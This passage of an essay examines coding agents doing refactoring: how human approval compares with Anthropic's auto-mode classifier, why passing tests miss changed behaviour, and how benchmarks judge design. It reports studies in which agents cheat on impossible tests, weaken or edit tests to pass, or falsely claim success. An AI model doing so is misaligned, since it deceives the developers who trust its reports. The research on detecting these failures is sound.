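The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers did not, and adding the testers' judgement would have stopped only six more than auto mode did alone. About one in ten got past both, although the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. The one-in-ten figure is calculated from the others, which Anthropic published.

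The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the fall may reflect who was still being tested late in a session. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and someone who clicks through quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the study chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

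It is also unclear how well the result applies to developers at work. Developers know what ordinary commands look like in their own code and suffer if the database disappears, so they should be more alert than the testers, who had no project of their own to lose. But developers may have answered thousands of prompts rather than the testers' fifty, which could make them less alert.

People did much better in two other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged an agent's requests in email, document and purchasing tasks. Those who saw an ordinary prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which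 went beyond the user's request. Yan's figures imply that participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

So 13.6% is not a fixed property of human reviewers. But half the requests were bad in one of these experiments and more than a third in the other, and the participants' main job was to judge them. In a coding session, dangerous requests are rare and the developer is busy with something else. Anthropic's study is closer to real work in that respect, even though it used strangers' code.

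Yan's results also cast doubt on the idea that fewer prompts would restore people's attention. One group set standing rules beforehand and answered about 11 prompts, while another answered 18. The group with fewer prompts let through more of the agent's unrequested actions, mostly by approving them when asked. The two designs differed in other ways too, so the smaller number of prompts may not be the reason.

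Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. Its article doesn't give the number of harmless commands that the testers or the classifier blocked in this study, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. The March test makes it unlikely that the classifier won that way, but it was a different test on an earlier version. An independent replication would be more useful than more figures from Anthropic.

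In the article's second comparison, from May and June 2026, Anthropic took real sessions that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned people to a mode. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so mistakes in the manual sessions may have been more likely to cause serious harm.

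Even so, the gap in the experiment is too wide for these doubts to explain easily. For the average user, a classifier probably catches more dangerous commands than step approval, but that doesn't mean it is better than someone who actually reads each prompt. In March, Anthropic conceded that for such a person auto mode was "arguably a regression", and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

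### The billing refactoring, one prompt at a time

All of these figures concern actions that are bad in themselves or go beyond what the user asked for. But a bad refactoring can consist entirely of requested edits that each look harmless.

Suppose that the billing developer works in Manual mode and reads every prompt. The agent first searches for all the places that use the two retry helpers, which needs no approval. Then the prompts begin:

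| Prompt | What the developer sees | Why it looks fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add a shared helper | A short function that repeats a request after any error | Nothing uses it yet, and it is right for lookups |
| 2. Delete the lookup helper | A function disappears | The shared helper does the same thing |
| 3. Delete the charge helper | A similar function disappears | The developer asked for the duplication to go |
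| 4. Update the lookup code | One name changes | The behaviour stays the same |
| 5. Update the charge code | One name changes | It looks just like the previous edit |
| 6. Run the tests | A familiar command | All tests pass |

The fifth edit changes a single name, but it makes double charges possible. The evidence against it appeared at prompt 3, where the deleted lines showed that the old charge helper repeated a request only if the provider had refused the connection. To see the problem, the developer has to notice that condition, remember that the new function lacks it, and know why it was there. They could still catch the mistake at prompt 3, but there they are deciding whether to delete a function that looks redundant, and it is reasonable to approve that.

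Refusing a single edit wouldn't fix the design either. If the developer refuses prompt 5, the charge code will still call a helper that no longer exists. The agent will detect the error and propose another repair, quite possibly with the same fault. The developer has to reject the idea of a shared helper, or at least explain how charges differ from lookups.

Hossain and colleagues studied a related problem with data. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request itself. Participants approved 24% of unsafe requests when they were shown the original restriction and the combined effect of the steps, compared with 55% when they saw an ordinary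 prompt. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the information. The remaining difference could be chance.

Showing combined effects might also help with refactoring, but the billing case is harder in one respect. The user in the auditor example had stated the rule, so software could show it next to the request. Nobody had told the billing agent not to repeat a charge after a broken connection, and the rule existed only as a condition in the function the agent deleted. A useful approval prompt would have to explain that charges will now repeat after errors that used to stop them, and an agent that understood this would probably not have merged the helpers.

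Auto mode wouldn't catch the mistake either. The first five actions are edits in the working folder, so the classifier never receives them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, describes the same exemption in a recent version of Claude Code. The classifier does receive the test command and later the commit and the push, but these are all normal parts of the job.

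Sending the edits to the classifier would probably not help much, because it checks for destructive or unauthorised actions, and the developer had authorised this one. A few of its rules concern code, such as one against disabling tests that protect security, but none covers whether two functions should be merged. The classifier's 89% and the testers' 13.6% therefore don't measure how well either would do with the merged helper.

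### When a question is still worth the wait

Step approval is most useful for catching a wrong direction early. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or was changing more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. Anthropic's study measured how well people catch such commands, so it did not cover much of what developers look for when they watch an agent. Catching a wrong direction early matters a great deal in a refactoring, because if the developer stops the agent at the third of sixty edits, neither of them has to untangle the other fifty-seven.

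The developers in this survey were describing interruptions, though, and a developer can interrupt an agent without approving each edit. Step approval also requires somebody to be there throughout the run. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16 seconds over an ordinary prompt. At that rate, sixty edits would take about a quarter of an hour, spread over the whole run so that the developer can do little else. A few planned stops would take less of the developer's time, for example one after the agent has written the shared helper and before it changes any code that uses it. In the billing example, the design is also easiest to discuss at that point.

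Unfamiliar code is another good reason to keep the prompts, and Anthropic recommends Manual mode for it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees found it hard to understand what an agent had done from the final result alone. A newcomer can learn how the parts of a service fit together by going through the steps one at a time. But newcomers are also the least likely to recognise a wrong step. A developer in their first week may ask why the billing service has two retry helpers, but they need someone who can answer.

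The classifier has a similar weakness. It has no information about a company's history, and Anthropic warns that it may allow a risky action when it lacks context about the environment. A person who has looked after a server for years may know, for example, that the folder named "old" holds this month's invoices.

The case for requiring approval is strongest for rare commands that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or replacing a branch's history. A refactoring seldom needs them, so approving each one adds little work, and the prompt stands out because it is unusual. In Claude Code, developers can set a rule that always requires approval for a particular command, even in auto mode. A prompt doesn't guarantee safety, since a developer can approve a destructive command, as Grigorev did with the one that deleted his course platform. A script can also get around the rule, so withholding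 the credential is safer.

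## Unchanged behaviour: what passing tests prove

In the billing example, every test passed after the agent merged the two retry helpers, even though the merged helper can charge a customer twice. The argument for letting agents work unattended relies on tests to show that behaviour is unchanged. Tests show this only for the cases they cover, which is enough for many refactorings. It is still unclear how often a faulty change passes the tests, and whether a team can find the fault before its customers do.

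### What has to stay the same

A refactoring preserves behaviour if the old and new code give the same result for every permitted input. It may change the result for other inputs, such as a negative amount passed to a function that accepts only positive ones.

A test suite tries only a small part of the inputs in I. One mismatch shows that the behaviour has changed, but however many tests pass, the behaviour could still differ on an untested input. Testing every input can be impractical even for a tiny function. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. A pass is therefore evidence that the behaviour is unchanged, and the strength of that evidence depends on which inputs the tests include.

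"Result" is harder to define than "every". *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) counts a program's outputs, exceptions (the errors it raises), externally visible state, timing and any other effects observable from outside as part of the result. For a charge in the billing service, this includes the reply to the customer, the requests to the payment provider, the database entry and the log line. Comparing only the replies would miss a version that answers "paid" but sends the provider two charges.

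Few teams want every detail of a program's behaviour to stay the same. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 refactor short Java programs and reviewed the failed tests by hand. Some tests had failed only because the model had reworded an error message. The researchers treated such changes as superficial, which is reasonable for programs that nobody depends on. In a live service, however, another program may search the error messages for the words "card declined". A report may show the first invoice in a list as the latest one, although nobody promised that the list would be in date order. If each retry waits two seconds longer than it did before the refactoring, the results are the same, but the web page that requested them may already have timed out.

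Nobody can tell from the code alone which of these differences matter, because that depends on who uses the service and how. A test records the team's decision that a particular behaviour matters. Where there is no test, an agent can't know whether the team considered a detail unimportant or forgot to test it.

### Faulty refactorings that pass their tests

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often tests miss a change in behaviour. They gave six language models 364 small Python programs from three collections of programming exercises. They asked each model to simplify every program and, in a separate prompt, to make it faster, which produced 4,368 refactorings. In both prompts, they told the model to return the program unchanged if it could not rewrite it safely.

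The researchers then used differential fuzzing, in which a tool generates many inputs, runs the old and new versions on each, and compares the outputs. They used 1,000 inputs for whole programs and 2,000 for single functions, and counted the behaviour as changed if even one output differed. They removed the refactorings that did not compile or ran too long, and compared the remaining 3,538.

| Collection | Tests per exercise | Refactorings compared | Changed behaviour | Changed behaviour but passed all tests |
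|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 |
| Total | | 3,538 | 933 | 202 |

The models changed the code's behaviour in 26% of cases, ranging from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 changes, or 21.65%. APPS has seven times as many tests per exercise as MBPP, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests take the same path through the code.

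A developer who sees that all tests have passed needs a different figure, the share of passing refactorings that are faulty. The fuzzer found no difference in 3,538 − 933 = 2,605 refactorings. If all of these passed their tests, then 2,605 + 202 = 2,807 refactorings passed in total, and we can estimate that the 202 faulty ones make up about 7% of them. The tests were clearly useful, since they cut the share of faulty refactorings from 26% to 7%.

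That figure does not apply directly to current agents. The models are old, and each gave a single answer without running anything. The programs were exercises, much smaller and simpler than a service that uses a database and a payment provider. Dristi and Dwyer also did not ask people to refactor the same programs, so we can't tell from this study whether a programmer would have done better.

Peitek and colleagues' results with a newer model are more encouraging. They had GPT-5.1 refactor each program five times in a row without showing it the tests. Of 59,489 test results, 1,070 were failures, and the pass rate fell by less than 1% with each round. The failures typically involved edge cases such as an empty input. These figures are shares of tests, though, whereas Dristi and Dwyer counted refactorings. A refactoring that fails one of its twenty tests is faulty, even though its pass rate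 is 95%. Peitek and colleagues also could not count the faults that the tests missed.

*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on current agents and real software, though it tests a harder task than refactoring a few functions. Agents running models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to move 20 open-source projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system without changing their behaviour. The researchers first ran the original projects and recorded the results as 130,118 checks. In 88 of 520 runs, the agent completed the move and passed every check for its project. Six more agents then had an hour each to find a difference between the two versions and prove it with a test that passed on the original and failed on the new one. They succeeded for 60 of the 88 runs.

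Few people would have thought to test for these changes in behaviour. ChartMuseum, one of the 20 projects, has two upload routines and chooses between them by reading a line at the top of the request. The original code cut this line off at the first space or semicolon, but the new version did so only at a semicolon, so a request with one extra space went to a different routine. In another project, the original code accepted a comma as the decimal separator in a time of day, but the new version read the same value as plain text.

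Sixty of 88 is far worse than one in fourteen, but the two figures measure very different things. The agents in Hong and colleagues' study rebuilt whole projects, with time limits of 6 to 30 hours, and a single difference anywhere counted against them. An agent merging two helper functions has far fewer chances to go wrong. None of these researchers counted the faults that customers met after refactored code went live, which is the number a team would most like to have.

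Hong and colleagues also found 30 runs that passed every check even though the agent had not properly completed the move. Unchanged code passes all its old tests, so a pass can't show that the refactoring took place. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that benchmarks such as CodeTaste therefore check for the requested change as well as running the tests.

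### Repairing a refactoring until it passes

Unlike the models in Dristi and Dwyer's study, an agent runs the tests and responds to failures. In *RefactorAssist*, Cordeiro, Noei and Zou (2026) built a loop that does this and tried it on methods and classes from ten open-source Java projects. StarCoder2 did most of the work, and its first attempts are probably much worse than a current agent's because it is an older open model.

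The researchers examined 300 failed refactorings by hand. In 24.3% of them, the model had misunderstood the surrounding code or invented parts of it. In 15.3% it had renamed something inconsistently, and in 13.7% it had added unwanted functions or variables. Another 11.3% were incomplete, and only 9% failed because of an edge case. Many of these faults are easy to notice, because a missing bracket or a leftover old name usually stops a Java program from compiling.

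Such faults are also fairly easy to repair. A simple program first restored deleted imports, added missing brackets and corrected obvious type errors, which raised the pass rate from 68.4% to 80.3% without using a model. For the remaining failures, GPT-4o explained what had gone wrong and StarCoder2 tried again, up to ten times. The pass rate reached 85.1% after one attempt, 89.7% after three and 93.4% after ten. Given only the error log and the diff, StarCoder2 repaired 39.7% of these remaining failures. Adding GPT-4o's explanations raised this to 70.8%.

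Current agents routinely run the tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the author could check. Few people are that consistent, and this counts in favour of letting an agent work alone. Refactorings that don't compile should rarely reach a reviewer.

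But Cordeiro and colleagues count a refactoring as correct when it compiles and passes its tests. The 93.4% is therefore a pass rate, and an unknown share of it consists of refactorings like Dristi and Dwyer's 202. The loop also stops at the first version that passes, and failed tests lead the model to correct only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. A refactoring that passed on the eighth attempt may be riskier than one that passed on the first, because the model made seven more changes with only the tests to guide it, but pass rates can't show whether it is.

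### The test that the billing service lacks

The billing tests can't charge real cards, so they use a stub, a stand-in for the payment provider that gives prepared answers. It can answer normally, fail a lookup or refuse a connection, but it never accepts a charge and then loses the connection before replying. The two old helpers differed only in how they handled that kind of error, so none of the tests could detect that the difference was gone.

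Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, would not have revealed the problem either. The test with the failed lookup runs every line of the merged helper, so the helper's coverage is 100%.

Suppose the service makes 50,000 charges a day, and in 0.1% of them the connection breaks after the provider has accepted the charge. Then about 50 customers a day may pay twice. With the old charge helper, the same 50 cases became problem reports that somebody had to look into. Some real providers let the caller attach a unique key to each charge and ignore a second request with the same key, which would make the retry harmless, but the provider in this example doesn't offer this.

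One short test would reveal the fault:

```python
def test_charge_is_sent_only_once_if_the_reply_is_lost():
    provider = StubProvider(lose_first_reply=True)

    try:
        charge_customer(provider, amount=100)
    except ConnectionLost:
        pass    # reporting the problem is correct

    assert provider.charges_received == 1
```

The stub now records the charge and drops the connection without replying. The test passes with the old helper, which sends the request only once, and fails with the merged helper, which sends it again, so the stub records a second charge.

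*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) reports that the faulty refactorings in its collection could change behaviour subtly, but that small, direct tests were enough to expose the changes. But it is hard to know which test to write when a rule exists only as a condition in the code.

Agents may make this gap more common. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agent commits that changed tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks are stand-ins much like the stub. More stand-ins don't necessarily make tests worse, and payment tests need them. But a stand-in fails only in the ways its author thought of. If the same agent writes the code and the stand-in, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

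### When the agent edits the tests as well

Suppose the billing service had included this test. It would fail once the agent merged the helpers. The agent could then give the merged helper a setting that stops charges from being repeated after a lost reply. Or it could change the expected number of charges from one to two, because the developer asked for the same retry code everywhere. In either case, it could truthfully report that all tests pass.

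Forbidding agents to edit tests would solve this, but it would also rule out many good refactorings. If an agent deletes a function, the tests that call it by name stop working, and somebody has to update them. Liang and colleagues point out that a test that passes after being edited may now describe the intended behaviour better, or it may be less strict.

In a refactoring, it is easier to tell which test edits are legitimate, because the behaviour is supposed to stay the same. An edit may update the names a test uses but should not change the results it expects.

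| Edit to an existing test | What it usually means in a refactoring |
|---|---|
| New function name or file path | The test follows the new structure |
| Check moved into a shared test function | Harmless, if the check is still there |
| New wording of an expected error | The behaviour changed, perhaps in a way nobody minds |
| Expected number of charges changed from 1 to 2 | The behaviour changed |
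| Check removed, or test skipped | Nobody is checking this behaviour any more |
| Stub no longer loses replies | The test still passes but has lost its purpose |

A team can partly automate this judgement. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, includes a rubric for cases where the agent has rewritten a check. The grader looks at the reference solution, and if the new check also holds there, the agent was adapting the test to the intended behaviour. A refactoring has no reference solution, but the old code can take its place. The team runs the edited tests on the old code, changing only the names. The test that expects two charges fails there, so it describes new behaviour. A weakened test passes on both versions, so the team also has to run the original tests on the new code. The rubric also covers new tests that can't fail; here that would include a check that the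 provider received zero or more charges.

Agents seem to weaken tests much more often when they can't pass them honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tasks in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests, while others used subtler methods, such as redefining when two values count as equal. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems and Claude Opus 4.6 on 45%. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates to 20% and 37.5%, respectively. *EvilGenie* (2025) also reports clear cases of cheating by both Codex and Claude Code on ordinary programming problems, in an environment that made it easy to edit the test files or write the expected answers into the program.

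Agents look better in tasks that resemble a developer's everyday work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, mostly because the tasks asked for new tests. They removed 101 lines containing checks, but the author found no test that an agent had marked to be skipped, and no case in which code passed the agent's version of the tests while failing the originals.

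Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects, some written with agents and some with no visible sign of one. Within the same project and for changes of the same size, pull requests with agents added tests more often, and modified or deleted existing tests less often. Few modified tests lost all their own checks, which would be the clearest sign of weakening. This happened to 0.79% of the existing tests modified in agents' pull requests and 0.49% of those modified in the others. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless, because a check can move into a helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. The study also covered only merged pull requests, so reviewers may have stopped the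 worst edits.

Refactoring is usually closer to this ordinary work than to the impossible tasks. An agent can always pass the tests without cheating, because the untouched code passes them. The pressure to cheat appears when the request conflicts with a test. For example, if the agent takes "remove the duplication" literally, the request conflicts with the test for a single charge.

A test can also lose its value without being edited. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode were good at repairing failing tests and did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. In the billing example, the agent might leave the old charge helper in the code and switch the service to the new one. The old helper's tests would still pass, and a reviewer would see no change to any test, even though customers' payments no longer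 went through that helper.

The agent's closing message is weaker evidence than the test results. The LessWrong forum post *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines real sessions for cases where an agent creates a false impression of success. Such cases were rare, but the post describes them as too frequent to ignore, given how much code agents now write.

### Getting better evidence before the merge

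The simplest improvement is to record what the old code does before the agent changes it. For the billing service, somebody extends the stub so that it can answer normally, refuse the connection, lose the reply or return an error. They run both old helpers against each case and write tests that expect the same number of requests. An agent can do most of this work. If the team merges the new tests in a separate pull request before the refactoring starts, any later edit to them will show up in the diff. These tests also preserve existing bugs, which is right for a refactoring, and the team can fix the bugs in a separate change.

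A test's expected results should come from running the old code, not from a model's idea of what it does. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made small changes to programs from a public collection, such as ending a loop one step early, and asked eight models to write tests for the changed versions. Of 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed on the code the model had been given. Over 99% of these passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. The models had apparently tested for what such a program normally does. Tests written this way could be wrong for a billing service with an unusual rule for charges.

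Asking the agent for more tests is not enough on its own. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that prompting four agents to write more or fewer tests hardly changed their success at the task.

A team can also run the old and new code side by side on generated inputs, as Dristi and Dwyer did. It has to vary the provider's responses, because the double charge depends on them. Trying 2,000 different amounts and customers will never reveal it. If the stub has four possible responses and a helper makes up to three attempts, there are only 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of responses, and a computer can try them all. The comparison should include the requests each version sends as well as the answer it returns. The team also has to hold dates and random numbers fixed, or the two versions will differ every time.

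Testing every input is seldom possible, and random inputs can miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of the inputs, n random inputs will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 0.1% of charges, 2,000 charges drawn at random from realistic traffic would reveal it with a probability of about 86%. If none of the 2,000 charges shows a difference, a fault could still affect up to 0.15% of all charges, at 95% confidence. In the billing service that would be 75 charges a day. It is therefore better to create the rare conditions deliberately than to wait for them to occur.

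Agents are good at looking for such conditions. When Hong and colleagues' agents found a difference, the median search took 17 minutes. A team that lets one agent refactor overnight can have several others try to break the result before morning, and a runnable counterexample is hard to dispute. If they find nothing, that is reassuring but doesn't prove that behaviour is unchanged. A model can also read the diff and flag risky changes without running any code. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* recommends this as an addition to tests.

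Finally, a team can check its tests through mutation testing, which deliberately adds faults to the old code. A tool makes one small change at a time, such as replacing "and" with "or", and runs the test suite. If all tests still pass, they can't detect that fault. In the billing example, the tool might change the condition in the old charge helper so that it repeats a request after any error instead of only after a refused connection. This is the mistake the agent later makes, and the tests would still have passed.

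Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time because the tests have to run again for every planted fault. If the suite takes 45 minutes, testing a hundred faults would take 75 hours on one machine, so it makes sense to plant them only in the code the agent is about to restructure. Some planted changes also don't change the code's behaviour, and somebody has to identify these. But if the changed charge helper passes every test, a developer has good reason to ask a colleague what the condition is for while it is still in the code.

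## Correct design: what a test suite cannot judge

Suppose the billing team adds the missing test for a lost reply, and the agent repairs the merged retry helper until that test passes. Charges and lookups follow their old rules again, so the service gives the same result as it did before the refactor for every request and every kind of failure. The change may still have made the billing service worse.

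### The merged helper after the repair

The repaired helper might look like this:

```python
def send_with_retries(request, is_charge):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return send(request)
        except ProviderError as error:
            if is_charge and not isinstance(error, ConnectionRefused):
                raise    # the provider may already have charged the card
    raise ProviderUnavailable
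```

The `if` line makes a charge stop after any error except a refused connection.

Some months later, lookups begin to fail at night while the provider does maintenance. These lookups feed a report that nobody reads before morning, so it doesn't matter how long they take. A colleague raises the number of attempts from three to ten and adds a pause before each one, and the report works again.

Charges use the same helper, though. When the provider refuses connections during the day, a customer at the checkout now waits a minute instead of a few seconds. Some customers press "Pay" again, which starts a second charge. Once the provider accepts connections again, both charges succeed.

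All tests still pass, because each call to the charge function sends the provider only one successful request. If the two old helpers still existed, the colleague would have edited the one for lookups, and charges would not have changed.

No test of behaviour could have exposed this weakness on the day of the merge, because two versions that always give the same results pass the same tests. They differ only in what happens when somebody edits them later. A team can write automatic checks on structure, such as a rule that payment code must not share functions with lookup code, but somebody first has to decide that this boundary matters.

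### What makes a design correct

A correct design is a structure that fits the system's intended boundaries and keeps later changes easy and safe. Both depend on facts outside the code, namely what the team wants to keep separate and which changes are likely. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes every design decision as a compromise with unknown future requirements. Its example is a code search tool built around text patterns, which works well until users want to search by the code's grammatical structure and somebody has to rewrite the tool.

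The merged helper could be a good design at some companies. If the provider's contract set one retry rule for both charges and lookups, keeping two copies would be worse, because somebody would eventually update only one. The team could also share the loop and let charges and lookups each keep their own retry rule and number of attempts. Programmers could reasonably disagree about which design is best, and they would need to know why the two helpers differed.

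It is easy to mistake other good qualities for correct design, and the repaired helper has all of them.

| Quality | Question | The repaired helper |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Does it give the right results today? | Yes, it passes every test |
| Tidy style | Is it easy to read and consistent with the code around it? | Yes, it has eight short lines and a clear name |
| Good metric scores | Are size, duplication and complexity low? | Yes, and there is less duplication than before |
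| Correct design | Does it respect the boundaries and keep later changes safe? | No, a change meant for lookups also affects charges |

### CodeTaste: 100 large refactorings

Design is hard to measure because there is no set of correct answers to compare against. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) instead used decisions that human developers had already made. They searched GitHub for commits that edited at least 45 files and whose messages suggested a refactoring, filtered the results, and kept 100 refactorings from 87 repositories in six programming languages. On average, the developers had edited 91.5 files and 2,605 lines per refactoring.

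The researchers gave coding agents the code as it was before each refactoring, without the project's history or open access to the internet. In one part of the study, the agents received a detailed description of the change and the reasons for it, which averaged 1,921 characters, or roughly 300 words. In the other part, they received only a focus area, such as "Improve internal organization and naming", which averaged 38 characters.

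The score has two components. The repository's own tests, about 1,640 per task, check that the agent hasn't broken anything. A set of about 81 rules per task then checks the structure. Each rule describes a code pattern that the human developers removed or introduced, and the researchers tried to filter out rules that depended on arbitrary choices such as exact names. They multiplied the two components:

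score = tests passed (1 or 0) × share of rules satisfied

An agent scores zero if it satisfies 90% of the rules but breaks the tests. It also scores zero if it changes nothing, even though the untouched code passes its tests.

The best model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with these averages over the 100 tasks:

| Instruction | Tasks with tests passed | Rules satisfied | Score | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
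| Detailed description | 76% | 89.0% | 69.6% | 1,978 |
| Focus area only | 87% | 10.6% | 7.9% | 632 |
| Focus area, plan first | 87% | 16.4% | 15.1% | 1,672 |
| Focus area, best of several plans | 81% | 25.5% | 20.6% | 1,539 |

GPT-5.2 passed the tests more often with the vague instruction than with the detailed one, probably because it changed only a third as many lines and had fewer chances to break something. A team that looked only at the test results would conclude that the vague instruction had worked better.

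Having the agent write a plan first, which a fresh run then carried out, nearly doubled the score. With only 100 tasks, the 95% margins of error are about ±4 points without a plan and ±6 with one. With planning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 6.2% to 10.7%, but MiniMax M2.7's fell from 7.0% to 3.4%.

For the last row, GPT-5.2 wrote several plans, and a second model that knew the human solution picked the closest one. An agent working alone has no such help, so it could not reach the 20.6% score. But the score suggests that GPT-5.2 sometimes proposed a better plan than the one it would have acted on. A developer who knows what the service needs could make the same choice by reading a few plans.

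### Spelling corrections and the wrong router

Thillen and colleagues also compared some of the agents' changes with those made by human developers. In Mockito, a Java testing library, the developers had split one crowded package into five, each with its own purpose, and renamed several central classes. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, told only to improve organisation and naming, mostly corrected spelling mistakes in class names. GPT-5.2 moved the code into the five packages only in the version with several plans.

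In Amazon's command-line tool, the developers had replaced an outside testing library with the equivalent built into Python, and updated 178 test files to match. GPT-5.2 instead added a small compatibility module that redirects the old name to the new library, and left all 178 files unchanged. The code works, but each of those files still refers to a library the project no longer uses. When GPT-5.2 planned first, it did edit the files.

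The instruction for Bytebase, a database tool, was "Refactor routing system". The human developers had tidied up page names in the web interface. Sonnet 4.5, which restructured how the server handles requests, and GPT-5.2, which removed an old function from the interface, both scored zero.

A short instruction can also work well. In gqlgen, a Go library, the agents had to "Modernize type declarations across the codebase". The human developers had replaced an old way of writing one type with a newer one throughout the code. GPT-5.2 did the same across 231 files and satisfied every rule, while Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 93% of them. This instruction was as brief as the others, but anyone who knows Go would probably interpret it the same way.

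Detailed instructions don't guarantee careful work. For Mockito, Sonnet 4.5 followed the detailed description almost perfectly but broke the build by running search-and-replace commands over all the test files. GPT-5.2 made its edits individually, and the build succeeded. This care took more computing time, which raised GPT-5.2's average cost to $5.17 per task, compared with $3.46 for Sonnet.

### Is the human refactoring the only good one?

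Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement with one human solution and that other solutions can be valid, so a score of 7.9% does not mean that 92% of the agent's designs were bad. The server code at Bytebase may well have needed restructuring. In Amazon's tool, Sonnet 4.5 correctly updated 144 of the 178 files but scored only 15.6% on the rules, partly because it imported the new library directly instead of following the project's own convention. Thillen and colleagues call this "a bit harsh".

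No people attempted the same tasks for comparison. A programmer new to Bytebase and told to refactor its routing system might also have chosen the server. The low scores therefore partly reflect how hard it is to guess what somebody else wants.

This objection explains only some of the gap. Correcting spelling mistakes does not reorganise a package, and adding a compatibility module mostly postpones the work. A team also wants a refactoring for its own reasons, and a sensible change to the wrong part of the code doesn't address them.

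The comparison with detailed instructions is probably the most useful result, because the model and the code were the same. GPT-5.2 scored almost nine times as high with the 300-word description. The description contained most of what the agent lacked, and it records decisions that somebody had already made.

### Newer models

GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, but the benchmark's website, LogicStar's *CodeTaste*, still lists only the paper's five models, so it doesn't show how much better a current agent would do with vague instructions. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* gives some idea of the progress on more specific instructions. In its 70 refactoring tasks, professional engineers describe what an agent should extract, combine or move, but leave the details open. An agent succeeds only if the tests pass and its change meets every essential criterion on a list experts wrote for that task.

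On 30 of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded less than 20% of the time, while Opus 4.7, eight months later, succeeded 45% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had the best result on the full set, 54.76%. Scale AI reports that newer models improved on both the tests and the criteria for structure.

The tests alone hardly separated good agents from poor ones. With the same simple harness, the models passed the tests on 65–75% of tasks, but the weaker models met all the essential criteria on under 35% of tasks and the stronger ones on 55%. Some agents moved code into a new shared module but did not delete the old copy, which left more duplication than before. Others combined two implementations and lost behavior that only one of them had, as the agent that merged the billing helpers did. Models that spent more of their steps searching and reading the code tended to do better.

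But these criteria don't assess whether the requested structure is a good one. An agent could earn full marks by merging the two billing helpers cleanly, removing the old ones and updating every call. The developer had already made the questionable decision by asking for the duplication to be removed. The team needed someone to ask whether charges and lookups belong together, and SWE Atlas doesn't measure whether an agent would do that.

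Other benchmarks now measure more than whether tests pass. Snorkel AI (2026), a company that builds data and benchmarks for AI, separates "basic" solutions, which pass the tests, from "tasteful" ones, which also avoid bloat and follow the project's practices. Claude Opus 5 reached 62.1% on the basic measure. In Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a change scores zero if it has a flaw that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition sells a coding agent and chose those tasks for their difficulty, so the score is weak evidence about everyday work.

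### What maintainers reject

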